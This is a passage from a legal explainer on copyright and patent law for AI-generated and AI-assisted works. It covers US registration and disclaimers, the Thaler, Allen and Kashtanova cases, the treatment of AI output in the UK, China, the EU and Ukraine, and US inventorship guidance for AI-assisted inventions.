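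I think editors should decide by merit, and use signs of AI writing only to choose which authors to question. The pledge is reasonable as a protest, but if careful reviewers refuse the joint paper, which is open about its AI drafting, less careful ones will review it. Merit alone will not settle the case when a good generated paper arrives, because the editor will still have to ask whether anyone can answer for it. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Greco reports that he has never met such a paper as an editor or referee, since the papers he suspected all had serious faults of substance.

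## Claiming United States copyright in AI-assisted work

Researchers can be fully accountable to an editor for a paper without owning its text, because copyright depends on who wrote the sentences and accountability does not.

Copyright does not require an application, but a certificate of registration helps the owner in court, because a judge presumes that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are correct. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year. It had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025 and thousands a year later, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a case about an AI-generated picture.

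### Filling in the application

Suppose an illustrator writes a children's story, generates the pictures with AI and repaints parts of several by hand. To register the book, she would take these steps:

1. She separates what she made from what the software made. Her text, her repainting and her arrangement of words and pictures on the page count. Her ideas for the pictures do not, nor do the hours she spent on prompts.
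2. She decides whether the AI-generated material is more than trivial. In this book it plainly is.
3. She excludes that material from her claim. This statement is the disclaimer, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Originality in the Age of AI* (2025) calls filling in the "Material Excluded" field the key to registration. A phrase such as "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" should do, because the Office wants only a brief statement, without a list of tools or percentages.
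4. She claims the rest, and answers the examiner's questions if there are any. The Office may ask to see the prompts and the original output.

Disclaimers are much older than generative AI. A publisher that adds an introduction and illustrations to a public-domain novel has to exclude the novel from its copyright claim in the same way.

Leaving out the disclaimer can later invalidate the registration. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated one because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. Researchers are at particular risk because they may already have told a journal that an AI system drafted every section. If they then claim all the text as their own, anyone they sue can produce that disclosure.

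The Office nevertheless relies heavily on applicants' honesty. It learned about the AI-generated picture in the court case only because the picture had made national news. Alex Garens, a lawyer for another applicant, told Managing IP (*US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted 'derivative' work*) that refusals would lead some artists to keep using AI without disclosing it. Garens was arguing for a client, but journals have had the same experience with authors. Applicants who don't disclose AI use take a risk even if nobody sues. The Office can start proceedings to cancel a registration when it learns of undisclosed AI material, and US copyright law sets a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly making a false statement of a material fact in an application.

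### Thaler's machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* reports that he named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner. The US Copyright Office refused because it requires a human author. The TMCA's *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?* reports that Thaler replied, among other things, that the picture was a work made for hire. Under that doctrine, an employer, which can be a company, is the legal author of what its employees create.

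In 2025 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Thaler. It held that the Copyright Act requires a work "to be authored in the first instance by a human being". The judges relied on parts of the Act that make sense only for people, such as the rules that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. These provisions would exclude companies too, except that Congress wrote separate terms for works made for hire. It has written none for machines. The words "in the first instance" also deal with Thaler's argument about employers, since a company can become the author only of something a person has created.

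The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* calls this "a final nail in the coffin". That fairly describes Thaler's own claim, but the refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the ruling, and it sets no national precedent. Another appeals court could still disagree, though none has accepted a non-human author in earlier cases about a monkey, a garden and a text attributed to divine beings.

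The refusal also leaves open whether people who use AI as part of their work can claim copyright. Thaler's question to the Court, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), concerned output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself because he built and operated the machine, but the D.C. Circuit did not consider this argument because he raised it too late. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* therefore describes the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work as contested, and advises clients to document their creative contributions.

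### Three routes to protection

After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that existing law was adequate, that using AI to assist human creativity does not remove protection, and that prompts alone do not give the user enough control over the result. It accepts three kinds of human contribution.

Copyright can protect human expression that is still visible in an AI system's output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew an image by hand and gave it to an AI system with a text prompt, and the system turned it into a realistic image, *Rose Enigma*. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the outline of the mask, the arrangement of stems and rosebuds and the placing of four leaves came from the drawing and remained recognisable. The US Copyright Office registered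 the image after Kashtanova disclaimed what the software had added, such as the three-dimensional nose and lips and the background lighting.

But in December 2023, the Office's review board had refused to register *SURYAST*, which Ankit Sahni made by putting his own photograph into an AI painting tool, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Copyright Office Review Board Denies AI-Human Authorship Claim for Third Time*. The two outcomes are compatible if the dispute was about what the tool had added, since Sahni already had whatever rights existed in the photograph and Kashtanova gave up any claim to the added part. Still, an applicant who read only the 2023 decision could easily have concluded that running a photograph through AI forfeits all rights.

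**Human changes to the output.** The artist Jason Allen edited an AI-generated picture in Photoshop. A Copyright Office examiner found that he had "added new creative authorship" and offered to register his edits if he disclaimed the AI-generated picture. He declined, and his case became the main test of the Office's position.

**Human selection and arrangement.** Kashtanova had earlier registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without mentioning that the AI image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures from "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. When the Office found out, it started proceedings to cancel the registration and issued a narrower one. The new registration covers Kashtanova's text and the way they selected and arranged the pictures with it. A rival may not copy the page layouts, but may print one of the pictures on a T-shirt, unless Kashtanova's own edits are visible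 in it. *(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2025) likewise says that in compilations generally, the arrangement may be protected while the generated elements remain free to copy.

In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image by Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the software company Invoke. Keirsey repeatedly marked regions of an AI-generated picture and had the software regenerate only those regions. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. Choosing parts and deciding where they go is closer to making a collage than to choosing one finished picture from a batch, which is what the Office says Allen did.

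### Allen's 624 prompts

Allen's picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. That September he applied to register it, naming himself as sole author without mentioning AI. He later told the Office that he had entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he could choose one and ask for variations. He then enlarged the image he preferred, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program.

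He described the kinds of prompts he had used, covering the subject, tone, colours, composition and style, but refused to reveal their wording. He said that doing so could be like "explaining a magic trick". After two unsuccessful requests for reconsideration, he sued in September 2024.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photographic portrait although a machine had recorded the image. Photographers also depend on luck, and nobody says they lose the copyright when a bird flies into the frame or the light changes. Allen argues that an artist may adopt an accidental result, and cites a 1951 appeals court opinion suggesting that an engraver startled by thunder could claim copyright in the resulting slip.

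The Office agrees that a machine may be involved and that an author need not do the physical work, but it replies that the photographer in *Sarony* had posed his subject, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light and shade, so those features of the picture originated with him. The case did not make everything in every photograph protectable. In a later case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter, an appeals court held that the copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them.

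Government lawyers instead compare Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts. The painter is the author, even if the collector has excellent taste. Courts have likewise held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, and a builder who gave an architect a thumbnail sketch, were not authors. A person can be the author of a work that others physically produce, but only if the others merely transcribe it, as a printer does a poem.

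Examples in the record show that Midjourney did not simply transcribe users' instructions. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 green ceramic owls that differed in shape, shade and eye colour, and Midjourney's own documentation warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. The Office infers from such variation that the prompt did not determine the picture. The effort of making 624 attempts does not establish copyright either, because *Feist* had already ruled out copyright as a reward for effort. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, Joshua Gans criticises the Office's position but concedes that he did not know what picture his own prompt would produce.

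The commission is a better analogy than the camera for a single prompt, but it is less convincing for the whole process. The lawyers write that at each stage Allen could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again, yet they also describe a variations feature that carried the style and composition of his chosen image into the next four. That is more like breeding roses than rolling dice. The Office can answer that an appeals court refused copyright in a wildflower garden that owed its form to nature, but breeding involves more control than the lawyers acknowledge.

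Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts weakens his claim more than the analogy does. If he had shown that they specified the number of figures, their dresses and the position of each light, the Office would have had to explain why those decisions differed from those in *Sarony*. Without the prompts' wording, the Office could only compare his general description with the finished image.

Judge William Martinez does not appear to have ruled. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and the copyright news site Copyhype (2026) mentioned no decision in its round-ups from 30 October to 20 November. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* records competing requests for judgment from Allen in August 2025 and the government in January 2026.

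A ruling may not settle whether prompting can amount to authorship. The judge reviews whether the Office acted reasonably on the evidence it had, so the Office could win without persuading him that it never can. The government argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back to be reconsidered. Its brief also states that the case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The Office's report likewise limits its conclusion about prompts to the technology available when it was written, and leaves open a different answer if prompts come to control the expression closely. An artist who now tells a model to move a lamp to the left and change nothing else, and gets exactly that, has a much better argument for authorship than Allen.

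### The text of the three papers

The same rule applies to text. The Copyright Office gives the example of a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, where the software decides the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. But human expression is more likely to remain in text than in pictures, because the output can repeat sentences from the prompt word for word.

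| Paper | What copyright protects | What the authors should disclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Nearly all the text | Probably nothing, unless the tool rewrote whole passages |
| Joint | The passages the researchers wrote or substantially revised, and any creative arrangement of their own | The remaining AI-drafted text and AI-written code |
| Generated | Nothing | Everything, so there is nothing to register |

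The researchers' draft is like Kashtanova's drawing. Their expression is still recognisable in the edited paper, so anyone who copies the paper also copies that expression.

The researchers own the copyright in only parts of the joint paper. They own the discussion because, according to the sample disclosure statement, they rewrote it. They also own their revisions elsewhere if these are creative enough, but correcting a number or a comma is not. Readers may freely copy the AI-generated paragraphs that the researchers did not change. The researchers are still the paper's authors under ICMJE's criteria, and their names belong on all of it. On the registration form, they could appropriately claim "text of discussion and revisions to other text" and exclude "text and computer code generated by artificial intelligence".

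Nobody holds copyright in the generated paper, because the single instruction used to produce it is too short and general to support a claim, even to the instruction itself. Much the same is true of the mathematics paper that Anthropic credited to Claude, except for any original expression Anthropic's researchers added when they improved the presentation.

Someone who puts their name on the joint paper's AI-drafted methods section does not infringe any copyright in those paragraphs, but a university could still punish them for plagiarism. Copying AI-drafted text can also infringe someone else's copyright, because the model may have reproduced protected sentences from its training data.

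### Licences and transfers for text nobody owns

Many open-access journals publish under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse an article if they credit the authors. The licence works because a reuser would otherwise need the copyright owner's permission. The generated paper has no copyright owner, so a company could reprint the whole text without credit, and the person who submitted it could not enforce the licence. In the joint paper, the licence binds reusers only for the researchers' own expression, and a reader cannot tell from the page which sentences are theirs.

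Researchers can transfer to a publisher only the copyright they have, so the publisher of the joint paper acquires rights only in the discussion and the revisions, and the publisher of the generated paper acquires none. Both publishers may sell copies, but neither can stop a competitor from selling the unprotected text. Publishing agreements also commonly require authors to guarantee that they own the copyright in the article. The joint paper's researchers should have that clause changed before signing, because the guarantee would be false.

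A publisher can use contracts to restrict copying of text that copyright doesn't protect. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* suggests restrictive licence terms as one substitute for copyright in AI-only material. A subscription agreement, for example, could forbid a library to republish the text. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, not someone who finds a copy elsewhere.

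Journals could clarify a paper's copyright status by printing a rights statement that identifies the AI-generated sections. This would be easy if a model drafted the methods and a person wrote the discussion, but practically impossible if both worked on every paragraph. In that case, the researchers could waive their own rights under CC0, Creative Commons' public domain dedication, so readers would not have to work out who wrote which sentence. The researchers would give up the legal right to attribution, but other scholars would still have a duty to cite them.

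## Copyright rules for AI output in other countries

India's copyright office registered Ankit Sahni's *SURYAST*, a photograph repainted by an AI tool, in 2020, and Canada's registered it in 2021. Both listed the AI tool as Sahni's co-author. The US Copyright Office refused to register the work. The Indian and Canadian registrations are weak evidence of ownership, because Canadian officials do not examine whether a work qualifies, and the Indian office later sent Sahni a notice withdrawing its decision. Judges and legislators in different countries also disagree about copyright in AI output.

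Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a court generally applies the law of the country where someone asks for protection, even if the work comes from elsewhere. In the United States, where copyright covers only human expression, anyone may copy a picture generated from a single prompt. But the American who typed the prompt might be able to sue a British website for copying it.

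### Britain's rule for works without a human author

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers text, music and art that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as the author. This copyright lasts 50 years, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for ordinary copyright.

Lord Young, then trade secretary, told Parliament in 1987 that the aim was to let people invest in artificial intelligence with confidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the government also had weather maps and statistical data in mind. A separate database right, introduced by the European Union in the 1990s, now probably protects much of that material.

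The department expects the "author" of a chatbot's output to be the person who typed the prompt. But in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), a dispute about pool video games, a High Court judge held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen, because the player contributed nothing artistic. Someone who describes a picture makes more artistic decisions than someone who lines up a pool shot, but a software developer could still claim authorship on the same grounds. OpenAI, at least, told the government that it claims no copyright in its models' output. Lawyers at Proskauer think the harder problem is output from autonomous agents that nobody meaningfully directed.

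It is also unclear whether section 9(3) protects anything. Copyright covers only original works, and British courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, a test they took from EU law after Parliament passed the 1988 Act. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, describes two readings. In the first, section 9(3) only names the author of a work that has already passed the originality test, which a machine's output cannot do. In the second, Parliament deliberately made an exception to the test. The department thinks a court would be unlikely to adopt the first reading because it would leave the section with no effect.

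Section 9(3) matters less for music and film, because producers own rights in sound recordings and films however little creativity went into them. British law protects a recording of birdsong and would protect an AI-generated song in the same way.

### The proposal to remove section 9(3)

The government asked whether to keep, clarify or remove the section in a consultation that closed in February 2025. Of the 11,520 people and organisations that replied, fewer than half answered these questions. Among those who answered them in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection unchanged. Many feared that large amounts of AI-generated work would compete with their own.

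The 78% figure does not measure public opinion, because most replies came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many people used template letters. Of the 34% who answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation, 41% expected a negative effect. The two questions attracted different groups, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the 78%. Some respondents may also have wrongly thought that removal would end protection for AI-assisted work.

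In March 2026 the British government said it preferred to remove section 9(3). It had found minimal evidence that anyone relied on the section, and AI companies had shown little interest in keeping it. Generating text and pictures now costs so little that the government doubted whether people need copyright as an incentive. It also pointed out that the United States and China attract more AI investment than Britain without such a rule. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), a journal article based on the section's lobbying and drafting history, had already recommended repeal.

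The government deferred the change, however, and will first monitor how people use the protection. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that ministers considered it premature to legislate on AI and copyright generally. Committee chair Caroline Dinenage noted in a letter dated 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. Section 9(3) therefore still applies, but people who generate pictures in Britain cannot know whether their rights will last.

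### Prompted images in Chinese courts

China has no equivalent of section 9(3), so its judges have applied ordinary copyright law to AI output. The best-known case is *Li v Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and had posted it online. Liu used it without permission to illustrate a poem.

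The court found that Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted his instructions after seeing the first result until he was satisfied. It reasoned that these decisions showed his aesthetic judgement and that someone else would have made different ones. The software could not be an author because it is not a person, and its developer had made no decisions about this picture. The court therefore recognised Li as the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

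Jason Allen used a similar process to make his prize-winning picture, but when he tried to register it, US officials concluded that the software had determined its expression. The disagreement is mostly about how closely a person must control the result. The Beijing court asked whether Li's choices had influenced the picture in an individual way. The US Copyright Office asks whether the person determined the lines and shapes in it, a much stricter test for anyone who works only with prompts.

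Chinese claimants also have to prove how they made a work. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect a picture of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer had used simple prompts and could not produce the original records of the process. Later that year the Beijing Internet Court refused to accept that a claimant had contributed creatively to a generated picture of a cat and crystals, because the claimant offered a reconstruction made afterwards instead of the original prompts and revisions. This requirement makes the protection recognised in the 2023 ruling much harder to get in practice. It also favours people who expect to go to court, since most users do not save every prompt.

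An AI-generated picture may qualify for copyright even if its prompt does not. In *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, the lawyer 정 (2026) describes a Shanghai judgment of November 2025 about six Midjourney prompts. An art company had written the prompts, which combined Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry. The defendants used the same prompts to generate very similar pictures, which they published online and in print. The company sued over the prompts, but the court dismissed the claim because the prompts were lists of conventional elements that conveyed ideas rather than expression. A prompt with a narrative structure or unusual wording might still qualify. Because the company claimed no copyright in its pictures, the court did not have to decide whether generating a near-copy from the same prompt infringes the first picture.

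Makers of larger AI-assisted projects have also won copyright cases. A Chinese company released a 47-episode drama, about an hour long in total, and within a day another firm had reposted the whole series under a different title with advertisements added. 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026) reports that a court in Wuhan held the second firm liable.

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first set of rules for disputes involving AI, but it left open whether AI output can be a copyright work. Under Chinese law a work must be a human creation, be original and have some form of expression. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) reports that the drafters found deep disagreement about whether AI output can meet these conditions. The drafters also argued that no country had yet made rules on the question, but Britain and Ukraine have. According to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (人民法院报,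 2026), the court plans to guide judges with reference cases and answers to their questions, and to make a firm rule later.

Legislation may come first, since the national five-year plan calls for rules on who owns AI-generated output, as noted in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). For now, a Chinese claimant can cite several favourable lower-court rulings but no binding rule.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs advised in 2024 that the number of attempts at generating a work does not by itself make someone its author, but that repeatedly revising instructions in response to the results may. In November 2025 police in Chiba referred a man to prosecutors for allegedly putting someone else's AI-generated picture on a book cover. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that the picture's maker had entered more than 20,000 prompts. A Japanese court may still disagree with the police.

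### The European Union's originality test

In the EU, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice explained in *Painer* (2011) that a portrait photographer meets this test by making free and creative choices, for example about background, pose and lighting, that give the picture a "personal touch". The department thinks the court's language is so closely tied to human qualities that wholly AI-generated output is unlikely to qualify. Ireland is an exception among member states because it has a rule much like section 9(3), but it is doubtful whether that rule is compatible with the EU test.

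National courts have mostly agreed with the department's reading. In 2023 a Prague court rejected a claim over a picture that a law firm had copied onto its website. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two people signing a contract. The court found no proof that the picture came from that prompt, but it also held that the prompt was only an idea and that the result was not a copyright work. In February 2026 a Munich local court refused to protect three AI-generated logos because the claimant's instructions had not shaped the designs enough, though it accepted that prompting could in principle amount to authorship.

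Records of the creative process may help less in the EU than in China. In *Mio and konektra* (December 2025), a case about furniture, the Court of Justice held that a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor decisive, because the creative choices must be visible in the object. Someone with a thousand saved prompts would still have to show which features of an AI-generated picture reflect their own creative choices.

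In a March 2026 resolution on copyright and generative AI, the European Parliament took the position that fully AI-generated content should remain outside copyright. The resolution is not binding and mainly concerns the use of copyrighted works to train models.

### Ukraine's 25-year right

A Ukrainian copyright law that took effect in January 2023 created a separate right for "non-original objects" that a computer program generates. The objects must differ from existing similar ones and arise without a person's direct participation. The right belongs to the owner or licensed user of the program and lasts 25 years. It covers economic uses such as copying, but nobody gets the right to be named as author. Works that people create with the help of a computer receive ordinary copyright.

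This avoids Britain's contradiction, since the separate right doesn't require a machine's output to be original. But the boundary between that right and copyright is hard to apply. Someone who writes a long, detailed prompt may have participated too directly to qualify for the separate right but too little to qualify for copyright, and could end up with less protection than someone who typed five words.

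### Whether anyone should own unauthored output

Copyright is meant to encourage people to make things that are expensive to create and cheap to copy. Most AI output, such as a generated illustration, is cheap to create, so this argument for protecting it is weak. The argument is stronger for the 47-episode drama, which a competitor copied in a day, but people presumably made many creative decisions in making it, so it could qualify as AI-assisted work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was expensive to produce, but copyright in its text would not help the company much, because others could still use the mathematics.

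Defenders of a separate right also argue that it would attract investment in AI. The British government's comparison with the United States and China is only suggestive, because those countries have larger markets and more capital. The EU's database right, which rewards investment without requiring creativity, provides better evidence. The European Commission concluded in 2005 that its effect on the production of databases was unproven. The EU kept it anyway, which suggests that such a right is easier to create than to abolish.

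Copyright in AI output could also lead to a flood of claims, because someone could generate a million pictures and own the rights to each for decades. An illustrator who independently drew something similar would not infringe, since infringement requires copying, but she might have to defend herself against an owner who argues that she could have seen the picture online. Respondents to the British consultation suggested cutting the term to between two and ten years, or protecting only the particular file, much as a sound recording right protects one recording of a song. Protecting only the file would help the illustrator more, because she would not have copied it.

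Many respondents wanted to remove protection for AI output because it competes with human work. Removing protection might not reduce that competition, since publishers could still generate pictures and could also reuse other people's AI pictures for free. But a publisher that wants exclusive rights would have a reason to hire an illustrator. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

The best argument for a separate right is that it gives people a reason to admit that a machine did the work. Where only human expression is protected, people who admit this lose all protection, and readers usually cannot tell if they lie. Ukraine gives them 25 years of protection, but they can still get far longer by lying and claiming ordinary copyright. That modest gain in honesty does not seem worth restricting everyone else's use of text and pictures that cost almost nothing to make.

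### The three papers abroad

The table shows who probably owns the text of the edited, joint and generated papers. The British column assumes that section 9(3) is an exception to the originality test.

| Paper | United Kingdom | China | European Union | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |
| Joint | The researchers: their own passages under ordinary copyright, the AI-drafted ones for 50 years | The researchers, for the parts they can prove they shaped | The researchers, for what they wrote or creatively revised; the rest is free to copy | The researchers, for their own passages; the AI-drafted ones may carry the 25-year right |
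| Generated | The person who typed the instruction, for 50 years | Probably nobody | Nobody | The person who typed the instruction, if licensed to use the software, for 25 years |

The joint paper's researchers would have trouble claiming copyright in a Chinese court because, according to their sample disclosure statement, they did not keep the drafting prompts. They could still claim it for the discussion, which they rewrote, if they had saved the drafts.

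If a journal publishes the joint paper online under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, people in all these countries can read it. A reader in Paris could reprint the AI-drafted methods section without naming anyone, but a reader in London who did so would probably be infringing copyright.

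## Naming the inventor on a patent

Copyright covers the wording of a scientific paper, but not a drug, device or process that the paper describes. Anyone who wants to control those needs a patent, which is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. A patent is stronger than copyright because it applies even to people who later make the same thing independently.

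### What an inventor must have done

An applicant defines the invention in numbered statements called claims. In the United States, the application must name everyone who invented something covered by at least one claim. Each inventor normally signs an oath or declaration that they believe they are an original inventor. A company can be the legal author of its employees' writing, but it cannot be an inventor. The patent right belongs first to the inventors, who commonly assign it to their employer.

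The US test of inventorship is conception, which courts define as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Someone who builds a prototype from another person's finished idea has not conceived it, however skilful the work. Writing the application doesn't make someone an inventor either, and patent lawyers often do it. Unlike authors under the ICMJE's rules, inventors don't promise to answer for the work afterwards, so inventorship has more to do with credit than with accountability. But a wrong list of inventors can invalidate a patent, whereas journals rarely retract an article because its author list is wrong.

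Nobody can patent a mathematical theorem as such. US courts treat theorems as abstract ideas, and the European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods. Someone might patent a machine that uses the mathematics, but OpenAI could not have patented its Navier–Stokes proof, so patent law does not settle who deserves credit for a proof.

### The DABUS applications

Stephen Thaler, who lost the copyright case about a machine-made picture, applied for two US patents in July 2019, on a "Neural Flame" and a "Fractal Container". He named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both. In place of a surname, he wrote that AI had generated the invention. He signed the inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf and filed a document transferring its rights to himself.

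The US Patent and Trademark Office rejected Thaler's applications as incomplete, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The court relied mainly on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual", which in US statutes ordinarily means a human being. The Act also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler pointed out that companies can infringe patents, but the court replied that this does not make them inventors. It also dismissed as speculative his argument that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

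The UK Supreme Court reached the same result on 20 December 2023. It held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to apply for a patent. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that officials must treat an application without a human inventor as withdrawn. British law therefore treats copyright and patents inconsistently. Someone who prompts a machine to draw a container may own copyright in the drawing for 50 years, but cannot patent the container if the machine invented it.

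In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also held that only people can be inventors, but it let Thaler be named as the person who "caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention", according to the legal news service MLex. The law firm Baker McKenzie, relying on the DABUS campaign's own website, counts Germany among the places that rejected the applications. The court did reject DABUS as inventor, but Baker McKenzie's description omits the wording the court allowed, which is the part of the ruling most useful to other applicants.

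In Australia, a judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021. An appeal court reversed the decision, and the highest court then ended the case, as Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* recounts. South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves one, so the grant, like Canada's copyright registration of *SURYAST*, is weak evidence about the law.

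In the latest ruling, on 4 March 2026, Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal, making final a 2025 judgment that only inventions by natural persons qualify for a patent, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre. In that judgment, the Intellectual Property High Court (2025) treated protection for AI inventions as a question of legislative policy.

Thaler insisted that he had contributed nothing to the ideas, and the American and British patent offices did not dispute this in court. The courts therefore never examined whether DABUS had invented anything. They also had no reason to decide how much a person must contribute when AI does part of the work, and the Federal Circuit expressly left that question open.

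### From significant contribution to conception

The Patent Office tried to answer it in February 2024. Under the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), at least one person had to have contributed significantly to each claim. The office borrowed its test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventors. Each person must:

1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to making it work;
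2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

The office applied these factors even when one person had worked alone with an AI system. In effect, it assessed the person's contribution as if the AI were a co-inventor, although an AI could never be named as one. Giving the AI a problem, or owning or supervising the system, was not enough to qualify a person as an inventor, but constructing a prompt to elicit a particular solution might be.

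On 28 November 2025, under a new director, the office withdrew all of this. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) restricts the *Pannu* factors to disputes among people and classes AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases. A person who works alone with AI must meet the ordinary standard for conception, which requires having a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan, and knowing every element of the claim clearly enough that a person of ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experimentation.

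Masanka (2026), in *The Human Element*, a law firm's commentary, thinks the change is right because the *Pannu* test compares people with one another, not with their tools. Rich and Borella (2025), on the blog Patent Docs, attribute the change to the new administration, because both versions rest on the same court decisions. They expect examiners to be more flexible.

The new test looks stricter as written, though. In 2024 a person could qualify by supplying a significant part of the idea while the AI supplied the rest. Now the person must have the whole idea, because no machine can be credited with any part of it. The test is easier to pass only if people may count what the AI told them as part of their own idea. The office implies that they may, since it accepts that AI systems can "generate ideas" and cites an 1853 Supreme Court ruling that an inventor may draw on books and on conversations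 with experts. But that ruling concerned Samuel Morse, who had used other people's knowledge to work out his own telegraph, so it offers little support when the AI delivers the finished solution.

### A hundred molecules

Suppose a chemist wants a drug that blocks an enzyme. She describes the enzyme to a model, which proposes the structures of 100 molecules. She picks three, makes them, finds that they work and applies for a patent on them.

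Under the 2024 test, the chemist's request to the model would not have made her an inventor, and neither would spotting a promising molecule on the list if its usefulness was obvious to any chemist. Making and testing a molecule that someone else has fully conceived does not normally make a person an inventor either. But chemistry is unpredictable, and courts sometimes hold that nobody has conceived a compound until an experiment succeeds. The office accepted that a successful experiment on an AI system's output could be a significant contribution. So she would probably have been the inventor of her three molecules, unless the tests only confirmed the model's predictions by routine methods.

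Under the 2025 test, she had only a research goal when she typed her request. By the end she could precisely describe each molecule's structure, how to make it and what it does. An examiner would almost certainly accept her as the inventor, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are its inventors. A court might not accept her, because if a colleague had handed her the three structures, the colleague would have conceived them. A judge could likewise conclude that the model conceived these molecules and no person did.

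Small changes to what she did give different answers:

| What the chemist did | February 2024 test | November 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Designed the molecule herself and had AI draft the application | Inventor | Inventor |
| Asked for a drug and claimed the model's first suggestion, untested | Not an inventor | Probably not an inventor, because she had only a goal |
| Picked three of 100, made them and tested them | Probably the inventor, if this took more than routine skill | Inventor in the eyes of an examiner, but unsettled in court |
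| Redesigned one of the three to make it less toxic | Inventor of the redesigned molecule | Inventor of the redesigned molecule |

She would be unwise to claim the other 97. Her only evidence for them is the model's output, and patent law separately requires an application to explain how to make and use what it claims.

The model's engineers are not inventors merely because they built it. Under the 2024 guidance, though, someone who trained a system to solve a specific problem could qualify as an inventor. Today an engineer who had trained the model on this enzyme could still argue that they were a joint inventor with the chemist, and the outcome would depend on the *Pannu* factors.

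### What happens if nobody conceived it

The 2024 guidance told applicants to cancel or amend any claim to which no person had contributed significantly. They could not fix such a claim by adding an inventor's name, because it had no inventor. The same follows from the 2025 test, although the new guidance does not describe this case. If the problem comes to light after the patent is granted, a court can invalidate the patent.

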